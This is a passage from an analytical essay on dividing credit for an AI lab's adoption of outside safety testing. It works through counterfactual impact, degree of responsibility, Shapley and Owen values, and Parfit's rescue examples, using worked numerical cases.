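If *x* is 10, the total is 300, and if *x* is 30, it is 180. The total falls to 120 only when *x* reaches 40, at which point three separate projects would have been worth as much as the joint one. Better alternatives therefore reduce the excess, but in this example they remove it only if the organizations had nothing to gain from working together. Organizations with good reasons to cooperate should expect their separate impacts to add up to more than they achieved together.

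The other reason, that a similar organization would have stepped in, has a larger effect and can reduce the separate impacts to zero.

### When another contributor would have been enough

In version 2, B would have been enough if A had stayed out, so A's impact is 120 − 120 = 0. B's impact is zero for the same reason. The insiders are still indispensable, so their impact is 120.

These three figures add up to 120, so a funder who checks only the total will find nothing wrong. But they suggest that the insiders did everything, when the insiders needed help from A or B. If neither had helped, all 120 units would have been lost.

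*Shapley values* illustrates redundancy with calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed independently. If either had never lived, we would still have had it from the other, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero on one of the most valuable discoveries in mathematics. The essay also suggests that similar doubts explain why GiveWell listed the Iodine Global Network, which promotes iodized salt, as a standout charity but didn't fully recommend it. If another organization would have taken its place, the network's counterfactual impact would be zero, however many people benefited.

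Dividing each party's impact by the number of parties does not always make the claims add up. In version 1 it gives everyone 40 units, which add up correctly. In version 2 it gives the insiders 40 and the others nothing, leaving 80 units uncredited. The same essay points out that division cannot help Newton and Leibniz, whose impacts are both zero. This failure is one of the main arguments for the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's added value over every order in which the parties could have joined.

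#### Whether zero is the wrong answer

Some people accept that each organization's counterfactual impact can be zero. In the discussion under Savoie's post, an evaluator from Founders Pledge imagined 100 organizations working for a policy change when any 50 of them would have been enough. The evaluator argued that funding one of the hundred made no difference, whereas dividing the credit would give that organization a hundredth of the impact. Zero is the useful answer for a donor considering one more grant to a crowded campaign, because it is a reason to look elsewhere.

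An organization's counterfactual impact is a useful guide only as long as the others stay. If donors abandon one organization after another because each has an impact of zero, the campaign survives the first 50 departures and fails at the 51st. Once 50 organizations remain, every one of them is necessary and has an impact equal to the whole change. Version 2 can survive only one departure. If B's funder withdraws because B's impact is zero, A's impact rises from 0 to 120 without A doing anything differently. The funders of A and B could also withdraw at once, each relying on the other, and the whole change would be lost.

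Harm works the same way. *Shapley values* gives the example of ten people who each reproduce GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it freely. All the damage comes from the first release, which any of the ten would have made if the others had not, so each can truthfully say that staying out would have prevented nothing. Few people would accept this excuse from all ten, which suggests that we sometimes want to measure people's involvement as well as the difference they made.

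#### Who got there first

Version 2 doesn't specify how the executives came to agree. They might have considered A's results and B's threat of a public campaign at the same meeting, and either would have been enough to persuade them. Philosophers call this symmetrical overdetermination. They call it preemption when one sufficient cause produces the outcome before another can.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two forms of preemption. In the first, two assassins aim at a dictator, and one holds fire on seeing the other pull the trigger. In the second, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's reaches the same spot. At the lab, the first form would occur if organization B called off its campaign on hearing that organization A had already convinced the executives. The second would occur if B went ahead and protested outside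 the building where the executives had signed the procedure that morning.

Suzy's throw has a counterfactual impact of roughly zero, because Billy would have broken the bottle anyway. Yet almost everyone would say that Suzy, not Billy, broke it. Similarly, even if an evaluator established from minutes and dates that A's demonstration persuaded the executives and B's campaign arrived too late, A's counterfactual impact would still be zero. Lewis thought that when two sufficient causes arrive together, people have no clear judgment about which was the cause.

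Lewis could explain the assassins case by tracing the steps between cause and effect. Once the bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already given up, so the death depends on that bullet. The explanation fails for Suzy because Billy's rock is still on its way at every step. Lewis later revised the theory, partly to deal with such cases, and philosophers still disagree about how well the revision works.

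For someone awarding praise or a prize, it matters which organization persuaded the lab first, so records of meetings are worth looking for. A funder who asks what would have happened without A can usually ignore the order, but not if B would have succeeded much later, because then A made the change happen sooner.

### How close each contributor came to being decisive

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a measure that doesn't fall to zero as soon as a contributor has a backup. They call it the degree of responsibility and define it as:

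Degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the result depended on the contributor alone. Someone who isn't a cause gets zero.

The main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes and the loser five, each of the six supporters is decisive. Nothing else has to change, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single vote is decisive, but changing five votes would make the result 6–5 and each remaining supporter decisive. So *k* is 5, and every voter has a degree of 1/6.

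In version 1, the change at the lab depends on each of the three parties, so each has a degree of 1. In version 2, only the insiders have a degree of 1. A isn't decisive, but would be if B had stayed out. Because this requires changing one fact, A's degree is 1/2, and B's is 1/2 for the same reason. The degrees add up to 3 in version 1 and to 2 in version 2.

#### What the degree measures

The number measures how close the result came to depending on someone. Chockler and Halpern say that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also apply the measure to computer systems, where a part with a degree of 1 has no backup. A system can lose any two parts with a degree of 1/3 and still work.

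A funder could use the degree of responsibility in the same way. In version 2, the insiders' degree of 1 means that the whole effort would fail if they left the company, while A and B each have one backup. Counterfactual impact also identifies the insiders, but it is zero whether an organization has one backup or fifty. The degree of responsibility is 1/2 with one backup and 1/51 with fifty.

#### Why it is not a share

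Shares of a result must add up to the whole, but these degrees rarely do. The degrees of the eleven voters in the unanimous election add up to 11/6, and those of the six winning voters in the close one add up to 6. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) warns that although the degree lies between 0 and 1, it "does not act like probability at all".

Legal damages show why the difference matters. Suppose the broken bottle was worth $100. If either rock alone would have broken it and both hit at once, Suzy and Billy each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and Chockler and Halpern ask whether each should pay $50. If it took both rocks, each has a degree of 1, but the total they owe is still limited to the $100 the owner lost. The degrees of responsibility don't set that limit. American courts often refuse to reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility just because another also caused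 the harm, and they may let the owner collect the full amount from whichever of them can pay.

The measure also ignores how much each party contributed. Halpern considers two voters who control 8 and 3 votes, can split them, and both support the winner. The smaller voter has a degree of 1/2, and would still have 1/2 if it had one vote and the larger voter had 1,000. In version 2, suppose a journalist took B's place, and the journalist's one article would have persuaded the executives as well as A did. The journalist would get 1/2, the same as A, which spent $2 million. Halpern calls the definition naive and discusses several revisions, including weights for larger contributors and a degree that halves with each additional change required.

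*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) attributes the mismatch to the different purposes of the two measures. Chockler and Halpern designed the degree of responsibility to be compared across situations, whereas a share compares the contributors within one situation. The paper also translates the degree into a group-based measure, in which a player's degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest responsible group that includes the player.

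In the paper's example, players 1 and 3 form one such group and players 2 and 3 another. All three players get 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both groups. Version 2 has the same structure if we look at the groups just large enough to change the lab's policy, which are the insiders plus A and the insiders plus B. The insiders' degree then falls from 1 to 1/2. The first measure depends on who could have stopped the change by staying out, while the second depends on who could have brought it about and how much help they would have needed.

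Researchers who want to compare contributors have mostly used the Shapley value, as *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does.

The degree of responsibility may still be close to how people judge responsibility. Halpern cites experiments in which people seemed to use something like this procedure, and later ones in which they also considered how many different ways a person could have become decisive. If staff at campaign groups judge their own importance like this, it would partly explain why their percentages add up to more than 100 even when nobody is boasting.

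#### Not knowing which version is true

An evaluator rarely knows whether a real case resembles version 1 or version 2. Chockler and Halpern handle this uncertainty by averaging a party's degree of responsibility over the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. They call the result the degree of blame, but it can be used for good outcomes too.

If an evaluator thinks both versions are equally likely, A's average degree is (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 3/4. Averaging counterfactual impact in the same way gives A an expected impact of 60 units (half of 120 plus half of 0). B's is also 60, and the insiders' is 120 because it is the same in both versions. The total is 240, so averaging reduces the excess but does not remove it.

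The result also depends on whose beliefs the evaluator uses, and from what date. Halpern suggests that a person deciding whether to act should use the probabilities available beforehand, while someone judging past events should use what people have since learned. A funder who paid for A when B looked likely to collapse may have made a good decision, even if B later recovered and made A redundant.

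### When the change would have come later

In the examples so far, the lab without A would have had either three years of outside testing or none. More often, a lab would probably have made the same change later. Suppose the insiders in version 1 could have developed adequate tests themselves but would have needed another year. Without A, the lab would then have had two years of testing, worth 80 units, so A's impact is 120 − 80 = 40. With a two-year delay, A's impact would be 80, and it would reach 120 only if the lab would not have adopted testing during the three years.

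This calculation assumes that testing ends on the same date in both worlds, perhaps because a stricter law then replaces it. If a later start also meant a later finish, the lab would test its models for three years either way. A's impact would then be the benefit of having those three years sooner, which may be small, or large if the most dangerous models come out in the first year. An organization that claims to have sped something up should say when it expects the benefit to end.

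People also ordinarily distinguish between changing when something happens and changing whether it happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain affected when and how the forest burned, but in the commonsense view it caused the delay, not the fire. Similarly, if A brought outside testing forward by a year, "we brought outside testing to the lab" is misleading, while "the lab adopted outside testing a year earlier because of us" is accurate.

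#### Asking for a date instead of a percentage

The Founders Pledge evaluator who commented under Savoie's post found dates easier to interpret than percentages, which can be ambiguous. In the running example, a group that answers "40%" might mean that there was a 40% chance the lab would have refused without it, which gives an expected impact of 48 units. Or it might mean that it did 40% of the work, which doesn't measure its impact, because B could have done 40% of the work in version 2 and changed nothing.

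An estimate of when the change would have come without the group has a definite meaning. If a group says "six months later", the funder can convert that into 20 units, and someone who knows the lab can dispute it. The 80,000 Hours commenter described a similar practice, in which the organization usually assumed that a person it advised would have made the same career change anyway, six months to four years later, and rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact.

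The commenter added that such adjustments make it hard for the total to exceed 100%. They make this less likely but still possible. The lab would never have adopted testing if all three parties had been absent, so their joint impact is 120 units. If the absence of any one party would have delayed the lab by six months, their separate impacts are 20 units each and add up to 60. If it would have delayed the lab by two years, they add up to 240, twice the joint impact.

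Estimating such a date is still hard. A group has to predict what the lab, its competitors, lawmakers and other campaigners would have done, and it has an interest in believing that nothing would have happened for years. A single date also leaves out the uncertainty in the estimate. Suppose an evaluator thinks that, without A, there is a 50% chance the lab would have acted one year later, a 30% chance it would have acted two years later, and a 20% chance it would never have acted. A's expected impact is then 20 + 24 + 24 = 68 units. More than a third of this comes from the possibility that the lab would never have acted, which is probably the hardest of the three to judge.

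Evidence sometimes narrows the range. OpenAI said it was already revising its whistleblowing policy when the AI Whistleblower Initiative's findings arrived. If so, a new version would probably have appeared at about the same time anyway, and any influence the initiative had was on the wording. The range is much wider for Anthropic's decision to publish its own policy, because the initiative's campaign could have brought publication forward by weeks or by years.

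A legal deadline can limit how many years of a policy change a group can claim credit for. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030. If legislators had kept that requirement, and the audits had covered the same tests, a group that persuaded a lab to start the tests in 2027 could have claimed at most three years. Without such a deadline, the funder has to rely more on the group's own guess at the number of years.

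## The Shapley value as a rule for dividing credit

Organizations' separate counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the result, so splitting a fixed total, such as a prize, requires a different rule. In the running example, that rule would divide the 120 units that outside testing is worth.

The obvious rule is to divide credit equally, which gives the insiders, nonprofit A and campaign group B 40 units each. That seems right for version 1, where all three are necessary, but wrong for version 2, where only the insiders are necessary.

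Equal division also rewards every group on the list, even one that contributed nothing. Suppose a fourth group, C, sent the lab a letter that nobody opened. Dividing by four gives C 30 units and takes 10 from each of the others. Any sensible evaluator would remove C from the list, but that requires judging what C added, which equal division doesn't take into account.

### Valuing every combination

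The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 that does use it. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, the study of what groups can achieve together and how their members might divide the gains. An evaluator lists the contributors and gives each possible subset of them a value, which is what that subset would have achieved if everyone else had stayed out. Three contributors have eight subsets, counting the full group and the empty one, and the table that set up the running example covers all eight.

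Write *v*(*S*) for the value of a subset *S*. In version 2, *v*(insiders, A) is 120 and *v*(A, B) is 0. A contributor's added value is the amount by which the total rises when it joins a subset. A adds 120 units when it joins the insiders alone, and nothing when it joins the insiders and B, who would have succeeded anyway. The Shapley value is a weighted average of these amounts, which Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides, write in this form:

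φᵢ(*v*) = Σ [*s*! × (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

Here φᵢ(*v*) is contributor *i*'s share, *n* is the number of contributors, and Σ means that we add up the terms for every subset *S* that leaves *i* out. Each subset *S* has *s* members, and *S* ∪ {*i*} is *S* with *i* added. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. By convention, 0! is 1.

We can think of the contributors as joining one at a time, with each getting credit for the amount the total rises when it joins. We have no reason to prefer one order to another, so we average over all of them. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the members of *S*, and nobody else, have joined before *i*.

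With three contributors there are six orders, few enough to list:

| Order of joining | Who adds the 120 units in version 1 | Who adds the 120 units in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders, A, B | B | A |
| Insiders, B, A | A | B |
| A, insiders, B | B | Insiders |
| B, insiders, A | A | Insiders |
| A, B, insiders | Insiders | Insiders |
| B, A, insiders | Insiders | Insiders |

In version 1 nothing works until all three parties have joined, so the last to join adds all 120 units. Each party is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 2/6 × 120 = 40 units. In version 2 the credit goes to whoever completes a working pair. The insiders do so in four orders and get 80 units, while A and B each do so in one order and get 20 units each.

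The shares add up to 120 in both versions, and in version 2 A and B no longer get zero.

These orders are used only for averaging and do not reflect the sequence of events at the lab. If the minutes showed that A's demonstration had convinced the executives a week before B's campaign began, A and B would still get 20 units each. The rule likewise gives Suzy and Billy half the credit each for breaking the bottle, so it is a poor guide for awarding a prize meant for whoever actually persuaded the lab.

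### The axioms

Shapley's main argument for the rule was that it follows from a few conditions, or axioms, that a fair division ought to meet. The survey by Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, lists four:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to what the full group achieved | φ₁(*v*) + … + φₙ(*v*) = *v*(*N*) |
| Symmetry | Two contributors who add the same amount to every subset get the same share | If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) for every *S* without *i* and *j*, then φᵢ(*v*) = φⱼ(*v*) |
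| Null player | A contributor who adds nothing to any subset gets nothing | If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S*) for every *S* without *i*, then φᵢ(*v*) = 0 |
| Additivity | A contributor's share of two results together is the sum of its shares of each | φᵢ(*v* + *w*) = φᵢ(*v*) + φᵢ(*w*) |

*N* is the full group, and *v* and *w* are two value tables for the same contributors. "Efficiency" here means only that the shares add up to the whole result. The parties may still have spent their money badly or had a better option than working together. Some accounts, such as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, list three axioms because they combine efficiency with the null player condition.

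Shapley proved that only one rule satisfies all of them. Version 2 shows why they leave no room for choice. Any value table can be broken down in exactly one way into simpler tables, each of which gives a fixed amount to every group that includes certain members. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, set out the general method. For version 2 it produces three tables:

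1. 120 units for any group that includes the insiders and A.
2. 120 units for any group that includes the insiders and B.
3. Minus 120 units for the group of all three, which cancels the double count when A and B both take part.

In the first table B is a null player and gets nothing, so by symmetry the insiders and A get 60 each. In the second table the insiders and B get 60 each. In the third, all three are in the same position and each gets minus 40. By additivity, each party's share is the sum of its results from the three tables. The insiders get 60 + 60 − 40 = 80 units, A gets 60 − 40 = 20, and so does B.

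Symmetry and efficiency are hard to object to if one wants to divide credit into shares. The null player axiom gives group C no credit, since its letter was never opened. Additivity has less obvious appeal. Serrano describes it as the axiom with the least normative content, a mathematical property that keeps the calculation simple.

The Shapley value can also be justified without additivity. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young replaced additivity and the null player axiom with marginality, which requires that a contributor who adds the same amounts to the same subsets in two situations gets the same share in both. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies marginality, efficiency and symmetry. This is probably the better justification for using the rule to divide credit, since marginality directly requires A's share to depend on what A adds.

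### What additivity means

The additivity axiom is about two results that share the same contributors, but it is easy to misread. Nuño Sempere's essay *Shapley values*, which did much to explain the rule to people in philanthropy, mistakenly describes additivity as "order indifference", the idea that it doesn't matter who comes first.

Suppose 90 of the 120 units come from catching dangerous capabilities before release, and the other 30 from giving regulators better information. Additivity guarantees that dividing the 90 and the 30 separately, then adding up each party's shares, gives the same answer as dividing the 120 all at once. Likewise, if an evaluator divides 40 units at the end of each year, each party's yearly shares will add up to its three-year share.

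The order of events is lost earlier, when the evaluator draws up the value table. The table records who takes part but not when they joined, so a rule that relies only on the table can't account for the real order. Equal division and counterfactual impact don't account for it either.

A rule can satisfy additivity and still favor some parties because of the order in which it assumes they joined. For example, an evaluator could always treat A as joining first, B second and the insiders last, and credit each with what it added at that point. In version 1, the insiders would get all 120 units. This rule satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null player axiom. Only symmetry rules it out, because the three parties add the same amounts but get different shares.

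Sempere also wrongly suggests that the null player axiom follows from the other three. Equal division satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity, but it violates the null player axiom by giving C 30 units for the letter.

Neither slip affects the formula, but additivity should be understood correctly because it helps an evaluator who can't tell which version of events is true. If versions 1 and 2 are equally likely, A's average share is (40 + 20) / 2 = 30 units. B's is also 30 and the insiders' is 60, for a total of 120. Averaging counterfactual impact over the same two versions gave a total of 240. Because of additivity, the evaluator would get the same shares by averaging the two value tables first and then dividing the credit.

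### Sempere's case for using the rule

Sempere argued in 2019 that people in philanthropy should optimize for their Shapley values instead of their counterfactual impact. The argument relies mostly on examples where measuring counterfactual impact produces strange results.

One of these, which Sempere took from Rohin Shah, has two donors, Alice and Bob, with $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and yields 15 units. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and yield 10 units each. If Alice and Bob fund P together, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because P needs both donations. If they fund Q and R separately, each has a counterfactual impact of 10. Going by these figures, both would choose P, even though it yields 15 units in total and Q and R together yield 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for P and 10 each for Q and R, so comparing Shapley values favors the better plan. Concluding that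 donors should choose projects by Shapley value is a much larger claim than saying that the rule divides past credit well.

Another example concerns vaccination in an Indian state of 10 million people. The government spends $60 million and vaccinates 30% of them, or 3 million. An NGO then sends reminders, and the rate rises to 35%, adding 500,000 people. The government would have reached 3 million people alone and the NGO would have reached none, so the extra 500,000 vaccinations needed both. The Shapley value splits credit for these equally, which gives the government 3.25 million vaccinations and the NGO 250,000.

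Sempere uses a version of this story to show that our intuitions about credit depend on timing. We treat whichever party was there first as part of the background, so the NGO seems to deserve all the credit for the extra vaccinations if it arrives to find empty clinics, and the government seems to deserve it if it builds the clinics after the NGO has been ready for years. The Shapley value is the same in both cases because both parties were necessary.

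This is an advantage for lab policy, where research often goes unused for years before somebody creates pressure to adopt it. Campaigners and researchers can each easily regard the other's contribution as background.

Sempere admitted to being enthusiastic about the rule to the point of partisanship, and ended the essay by asking whether anyone knew of a case where it gave clearly nonsensical results. Sempere named the difficulty of the calculation as one of the main obstacles to wider use, and built an online calculator to help. But with three or four parties at a lab, the arithmetic takes a few minutes, and it is much harder to decide who the parties are and what each subset of them would have achieved.

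### Adding and splitting contributors

Suppose we add a funder to version 1 as a fourth party and assume that the change would have failed without it. Four necessary parties now share the 120 units, so A gets 30 instead of 40, as does each of the others, even though A did the same work and the lab adopted the same tests.

In version 2, if the funder is as indispensable as the insiders, those two parties get 50 units each, and A and B get 10 each. A loses half of its share, compared with a quarter in version 1.

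Splitting a party also changes the shares. An evaluator could reasonably list the people at A who develop the tests and those who demonstrate them as separate teams, both of which are necessary in version 1. There are again four necessary parties with 30 units each, but two of them belong to A. Counting A as two parties raises its combined share from 40 to 60 units, while the insiders and B each lose 10.

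A similar split has a different effect in version 2. A's route to success now needs both of its teams, while B can still provide the outside reason alone. Each team gets 10 units, so A's combined share stays at 20, but B's share rises from 20 to 30 and the insiders' share falls from 80 to 70. An organization therefore can't count on gaining from a split, but a split is likely to change somebody's share.

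Sempere found the same problem in the vaccination example. If one counts the government as ten necessary agencies, the extra 500,000 vaccinations have eleven necessary contributors instead of two, and the NGO's share drops from 250,000 to 45,454. So an evaluator who knows the government well enough to list its agencies will give the NGO less credit than an evaluator who doesn't.

#### Grouping the teams first

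In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a remedy, now called the Owen value, that first divides the total among groups and then divides each group's share among its members. It uses the same averaging as the Shapley value, but counts only the orders in which the members of each group join consecutively.

With A's two teams, the insiders and B, there are 24 possible orders, and the two teams are next to each other in 12 of them. One of A's teams is last to join in 4 of these 12, so A's group gets 4/12 × 120 = 40 units, or 20 for each team. The insiders and B also return to 40 units each. A proof cited by He and colleagues shows that the Owen values of a group's members always add up to the Shapley value the group would have as a single contributor. Grouping the ten Indian agencies would therefore return the NGO to 250,000.

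The Owen value replaces the problem of how to list contributors with the problem of how to group them. Grouping A's two teams is easy to defend, since they share a budget and a director. But A and B could also be grouped as "civil society", with the insiders as a separate group. Each group is necessary in both versions, so the insiders get 60 units, and A and B get 30 each. In version 1, A and B's combined credit falls from 80 units to 60 because they count as one group. In version 2, it rises from 40 to 60 because the insiders can no longer play one off against the other.

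Economists call the loss in version 1 the Harsanyi paradox, after John Harsanyi, who pointed out that people may do worse by bargaining as a unit than by bargaining alone. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, considers the Owen value a good measure when members cannot choose or change their grouping, as with the member states of a federation. Organizations that write their own annual reports, however, can often choose whether to present themselves as one contributor or several.

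Vidal-Puga also developed a rival rule, in which people who join a group keep their individual "right to talk", meaning their chance to make a proposal in the bargaining, so larger groups make more proposals. In the version that Vidal-Puga published in 2012, the groups' shares are weighted Shapley values, with each group's weight equal to its number of members. In version 1, A has a weight of 2 because it has two teams, and the insiders and B have a weight of 1 each. The rule then gives A 60 of the 120 units, the same figure that the Owen value was supposed to correct.

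The Owen value seems clearly better for dividing credit. Vidal-Puga's rule breaks the null player axiom, which Vidal-Puga acknowledges and defends on the ground that people who contribute nothing may still have bargaining power. That may be true in a negotiation, but nobody should be able to earn credit for outside testing by adding idle staff. Under Vidal-Puga's rule, if one of two organizations that shared a result equally teamed up with somebody who had done nothing, its group would get two thirds of the credit instead of half.

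### Where the list stops

The harder problem is that the list of necessary contributors has no natural end. A could not have developed its tests without earlier researchers who worked out how to measure dangerous capabilities. The funder could not have paid A without its own donors, and the lab's board could have blocked the procedure. The list could even include the researchers' teachers and parents. In version 1, each party gets 12 units if the evaluator counts ten necessary parties, and 1.2 if the evaluator counts a hundred.

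In a similar case from Sempere's essay, saving a life takes a charity, an evaluator, a philosopher who popularizes giving and a donor, so the donor's share is a quarter of a life. If a hundred parties were necessary, it would be a hundredth. Comparing shares across fields is therefore also risky, since one analyst may have listed four contributors and another a hundred.

The axioms apply only once somebody has drawn up the list of players, so they don't help decide who belongs on it. Including a few irrelevant groups does no harm, because removing a null player leaves everyone else's share unchanged, but including or leaving out a necessary party changes all the results.

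An evaluator can reasonably list only the parties who made a choice about this change during the period under review, and take everything else as given. The earlier researchers published their methods before anyone thought of testing at this lab, so their work is taken as given. The funder's donors gave to a general fund and made no decision about the lab, so they are left out too. If an evaluator wants to include the donors, they can be grouped with the funder, and the Owen value will keep them from diluting the shares of parties outside that group.

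This cut-off reintroduces the background that Sempere wanted to get rid of, and it favors whoever acted late. The shares also depend heavily on where it falls. For the first frontier safety policy, Anthropic and METR each get half of the credit if they were the only necessary parties, but if Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the content, was also necessary, each of the three gets a third. An evaluator could defend either list from the published acknowledgments.

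The cut-off also keeps the lab's board on the list, because the board made a choice, and this can produce strange results. Suppose the only necessary parties to OpenAI's 2025 reversal on nonprofit control were its board and the two attorneys general, counted as one party. The Shapley value would then give the board half the credit for abandoning its own proposal.

More generally, anyone who can veto a change gets a share of the credit for not vetoing it. An evaluator who finds this absurd can treat the board as the body that others were trying to influence and leave it off the list of contributors. The attorneys general then get all the credit. This calculation is often more useful to a funder choosing among outside groups, but it would be unfair to a board that had pushed for a change on its own initiative.

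### Values that nobody observed

Even with an agreed list, the evaluator has to fill in the value table. In some applications this is straightforward. Serrano considers a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law. One party has 35 seats and five others have 13 each. The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if it joins third or fourth out of six, so it gets a third of the power and the small parties get 2/15 each. Anyone can check these shares, because the seat counts determine which coalitions win.

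No such rule determines what a subset of campaigners would have achieved at a frontier lab. In the running example, an observer sees the full group succeed and perhaps what the lab did before any of them began, which covers at most two of the eight subsets. Ten contributors form 1,024 subsets, and nobody can rerun a year at the lab with different people missing. Other labs offer some evidence, since a campaign may have operated at one and not another, but labs differ in too many ways for this to count as an experiment.

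OpenAI's reversal shows how wide the range of shares can be when the groups that petitioned California's attorney general are counted as a third party. If their petition made no difference to the officials, the groups are null players and get no credit. If the officials acted only because of the petition, all three parties were necessary and the groups get a third. The public statements of OpenAI and the officials are consistent with either case.

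#### If the insiders might have succeeded alone

The running example makes the same point with numbers. So far the insiders alone have achieved nothing. Suppose instead that they had a 50% chance of getting outside testing adopted with no help from A or B. The calculation needs several assumptions:

- Success always means the full three years of testing, worth 120 units, and failure means nothing.
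- The funder values a 50% chance of 120 units at 60 units.
- A and B still achieve nothing without the insiders.
- All three together are certain to succeed.
- In version 1, the insiders and one outside group have the same 50% chance as the insiders alone. In version 2, the insiders and either outside group are certain to succeed, as before.

In version 1, A now adds 60 units when it joins last and nothing otherwise. It joins last in two of the six orders, so its share is 2/6 × 60 = 20 units. B also gets 20, and the insiders get the remaining 80. By the same reasoning, the insiders get 100 units in version 2 and the outside groups get 10 each.

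The last assumption is the easiest to doubt. One outside group might well improve the insiders' chances even if it takes both to make success certain. If one group raises the chance from 50% to 75%, each group adds 30 units whenever it joins after the insiders. That happens in half of the orders, so A and B get 15 units each.

| Assumptions | Insiders | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, insiders alone cannot succeed | 40 | 40 | 40 |
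| Version 1, insiders alone have a 50% chance | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| The same, but one outside group raises the chance to 75% | 90 | 15 | 15 |
| Version 2, insiders alone cannot succeed | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| Version 2, insiders alone have a 50% chance | 100 | 10 | 10 |

A's share ranges from 10 to 40 units, although the lab's decision and everything A did are the same in every row. Every row adds up to 120, so checking the total can't reveal wrong assumptions. The second and fourth rows are identical, but in one, A and B were both needed to raise the chance of the change from 50% to 100%, and in the other, either could have replaced the other. The shares alone don't show this difference, which is a good reason to publish the value table as well.

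A's share also depends on *p*, the insiders' chance of succeeding alone. If the other assumptions for version 1 hold, the share is 40 × (1 − *p*). An evaluator who thinks *p* is 30% gives A 28 units, one who thinks it is 70% gives A 12, and neither could easily prove the other wrong.

The best evidence about *p* would be an earlier attempt by the insiders alone. If they had proposed the same tests a year before A and B got involved, and the executives had refused, that would come close to showing what the insiders could do alone. But the executives may have changed their minds since then for other reasons, such as a new law or an embarrassing incident at a competitor. Records of such refusals are also usually inside the company, where the people calculating the shares can't see them.

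## Whether a funder should act on shares of credit

Even if everyone agreed on the value table, and therefore on each party's share of the 120 units, it would be unclear how a funder should use those shares. Sempere thought philanthropists should choose projects that maximize their own Shapley values. An older argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit suggests that people who choose this way can do much less good than they could.

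### Parfit's two rescues

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argued against what he called the share-of-the-total view. On this view, each contributor's impact is its fraction of what the group achieved, so if five people together save 100 lives, each counts as saving 20.

Parfit tested the view on two imaginary rescues. In both, floodwater has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people standing on a platform will raise the lift that brings the miners out.

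In one rescue example, four people standing on a platform are enough to save 100 miners. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. Joining gives the fifth person a share of 100 / 5 = 20 lives, which looks better than ten. But the other four would have saved the miners anyway, so if the fifth person joins, ten people die needlessly.

In the other rescue there are only four helpers, and all 100 miners die if any of them stays away. One of the four could instead save 50 people elsewhere. Each helper's share of the miners' rescue is only 100 / 4 = 25 lives, so on this view the one who could save 50 should leave, even though the miners would then die.

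| | Rescuer's share if joining | Saved alone elsewhere | Total saved if the rescuer joins | Total saved if the rescuer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a spare helper | 20 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| With every helper needed | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The view compares the first two columns of figures, but the rescuer should compare the last two. Chappell (2021) argues in *Parfit's Ethics* that we gain no moral insight by dividing any of these totals by the size of the group.

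Parfit also tried to repair the view by subtracting from the rescuer's share whatever joining takes away from the others. With a spare helper, joining cuts the other four shares from 25 lives to 20, so the rescuer's figure is 20 − 20 = 0, which correctly makes going elsewhere the better choice. But when every helper is necessary, the figure is still 25. So we also have to add whatever joining gives to the others, which is 25 lives for each of three people, and the rescuer's figure becomes 25 + 75 = 100.

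Both answers are now right, but each of the four helpers gets a figure of 100, so the figures are counterfactual impacts and no longer shares. Parfit's simpler version of the rule is to do whatever will benefit people most.

### Does the attack reach the Shapley value?

The Shapley value often improves on equal division, the method Parfit was attacking. But in both rescues the people on the platform are interchangeable, so the Shapley value also gives them equal shares of 20 or 25 lives. A rescuer who picks the plan that gives them the higher Shapley value will make both of the mistakes Parfit described.

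Sempere argued informally that the total benefit will be as high as possible if everyone maximizes their own Shapley value per dollar. The rescue that needs all four helpers is a counterexample if the fourth helper calculates shares this way. The other three have nothing else to do, but the fourth can save 50 lives elsewhere and prefers that to a share of 25 in the joint rescue. The group therefore saves 50 lives when it could have saved 100.

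A better value table avoids this by including the 50 people the rescuer could save without the others. Any incomplete group that includes the rescuer is worth 50 lives, and any group without the rescuer is worth nothing. If the rescuer plans to join, they add 50 lives when they come first, second or third in the order and 100 when they come last, so their share is (50 + 50 + 50 + 100) / 4 = 62.5. If they plan to leave, their share is 50, so joining is correctly the better choice. With a spare helper, the same method gives 26 for joining and 28 for leaving, so leaving is the better choice, which is also correct.

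This works because the two plans differ only in what the full group achieves. The Shapley formula divides any change in that total equally among the members, so the plan with the higher total gives everyone a higher share. But a rescuer who knows the totals can compare them without calculating shares.

Parfit's objection therefore holds against using shares to choose between plans, unless the shares come from a table that already shows which plan is best. It doesn't show that the Shapley value is a bad way to divide a prize among the rescuers afterwards.

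### Acts that matter as a group

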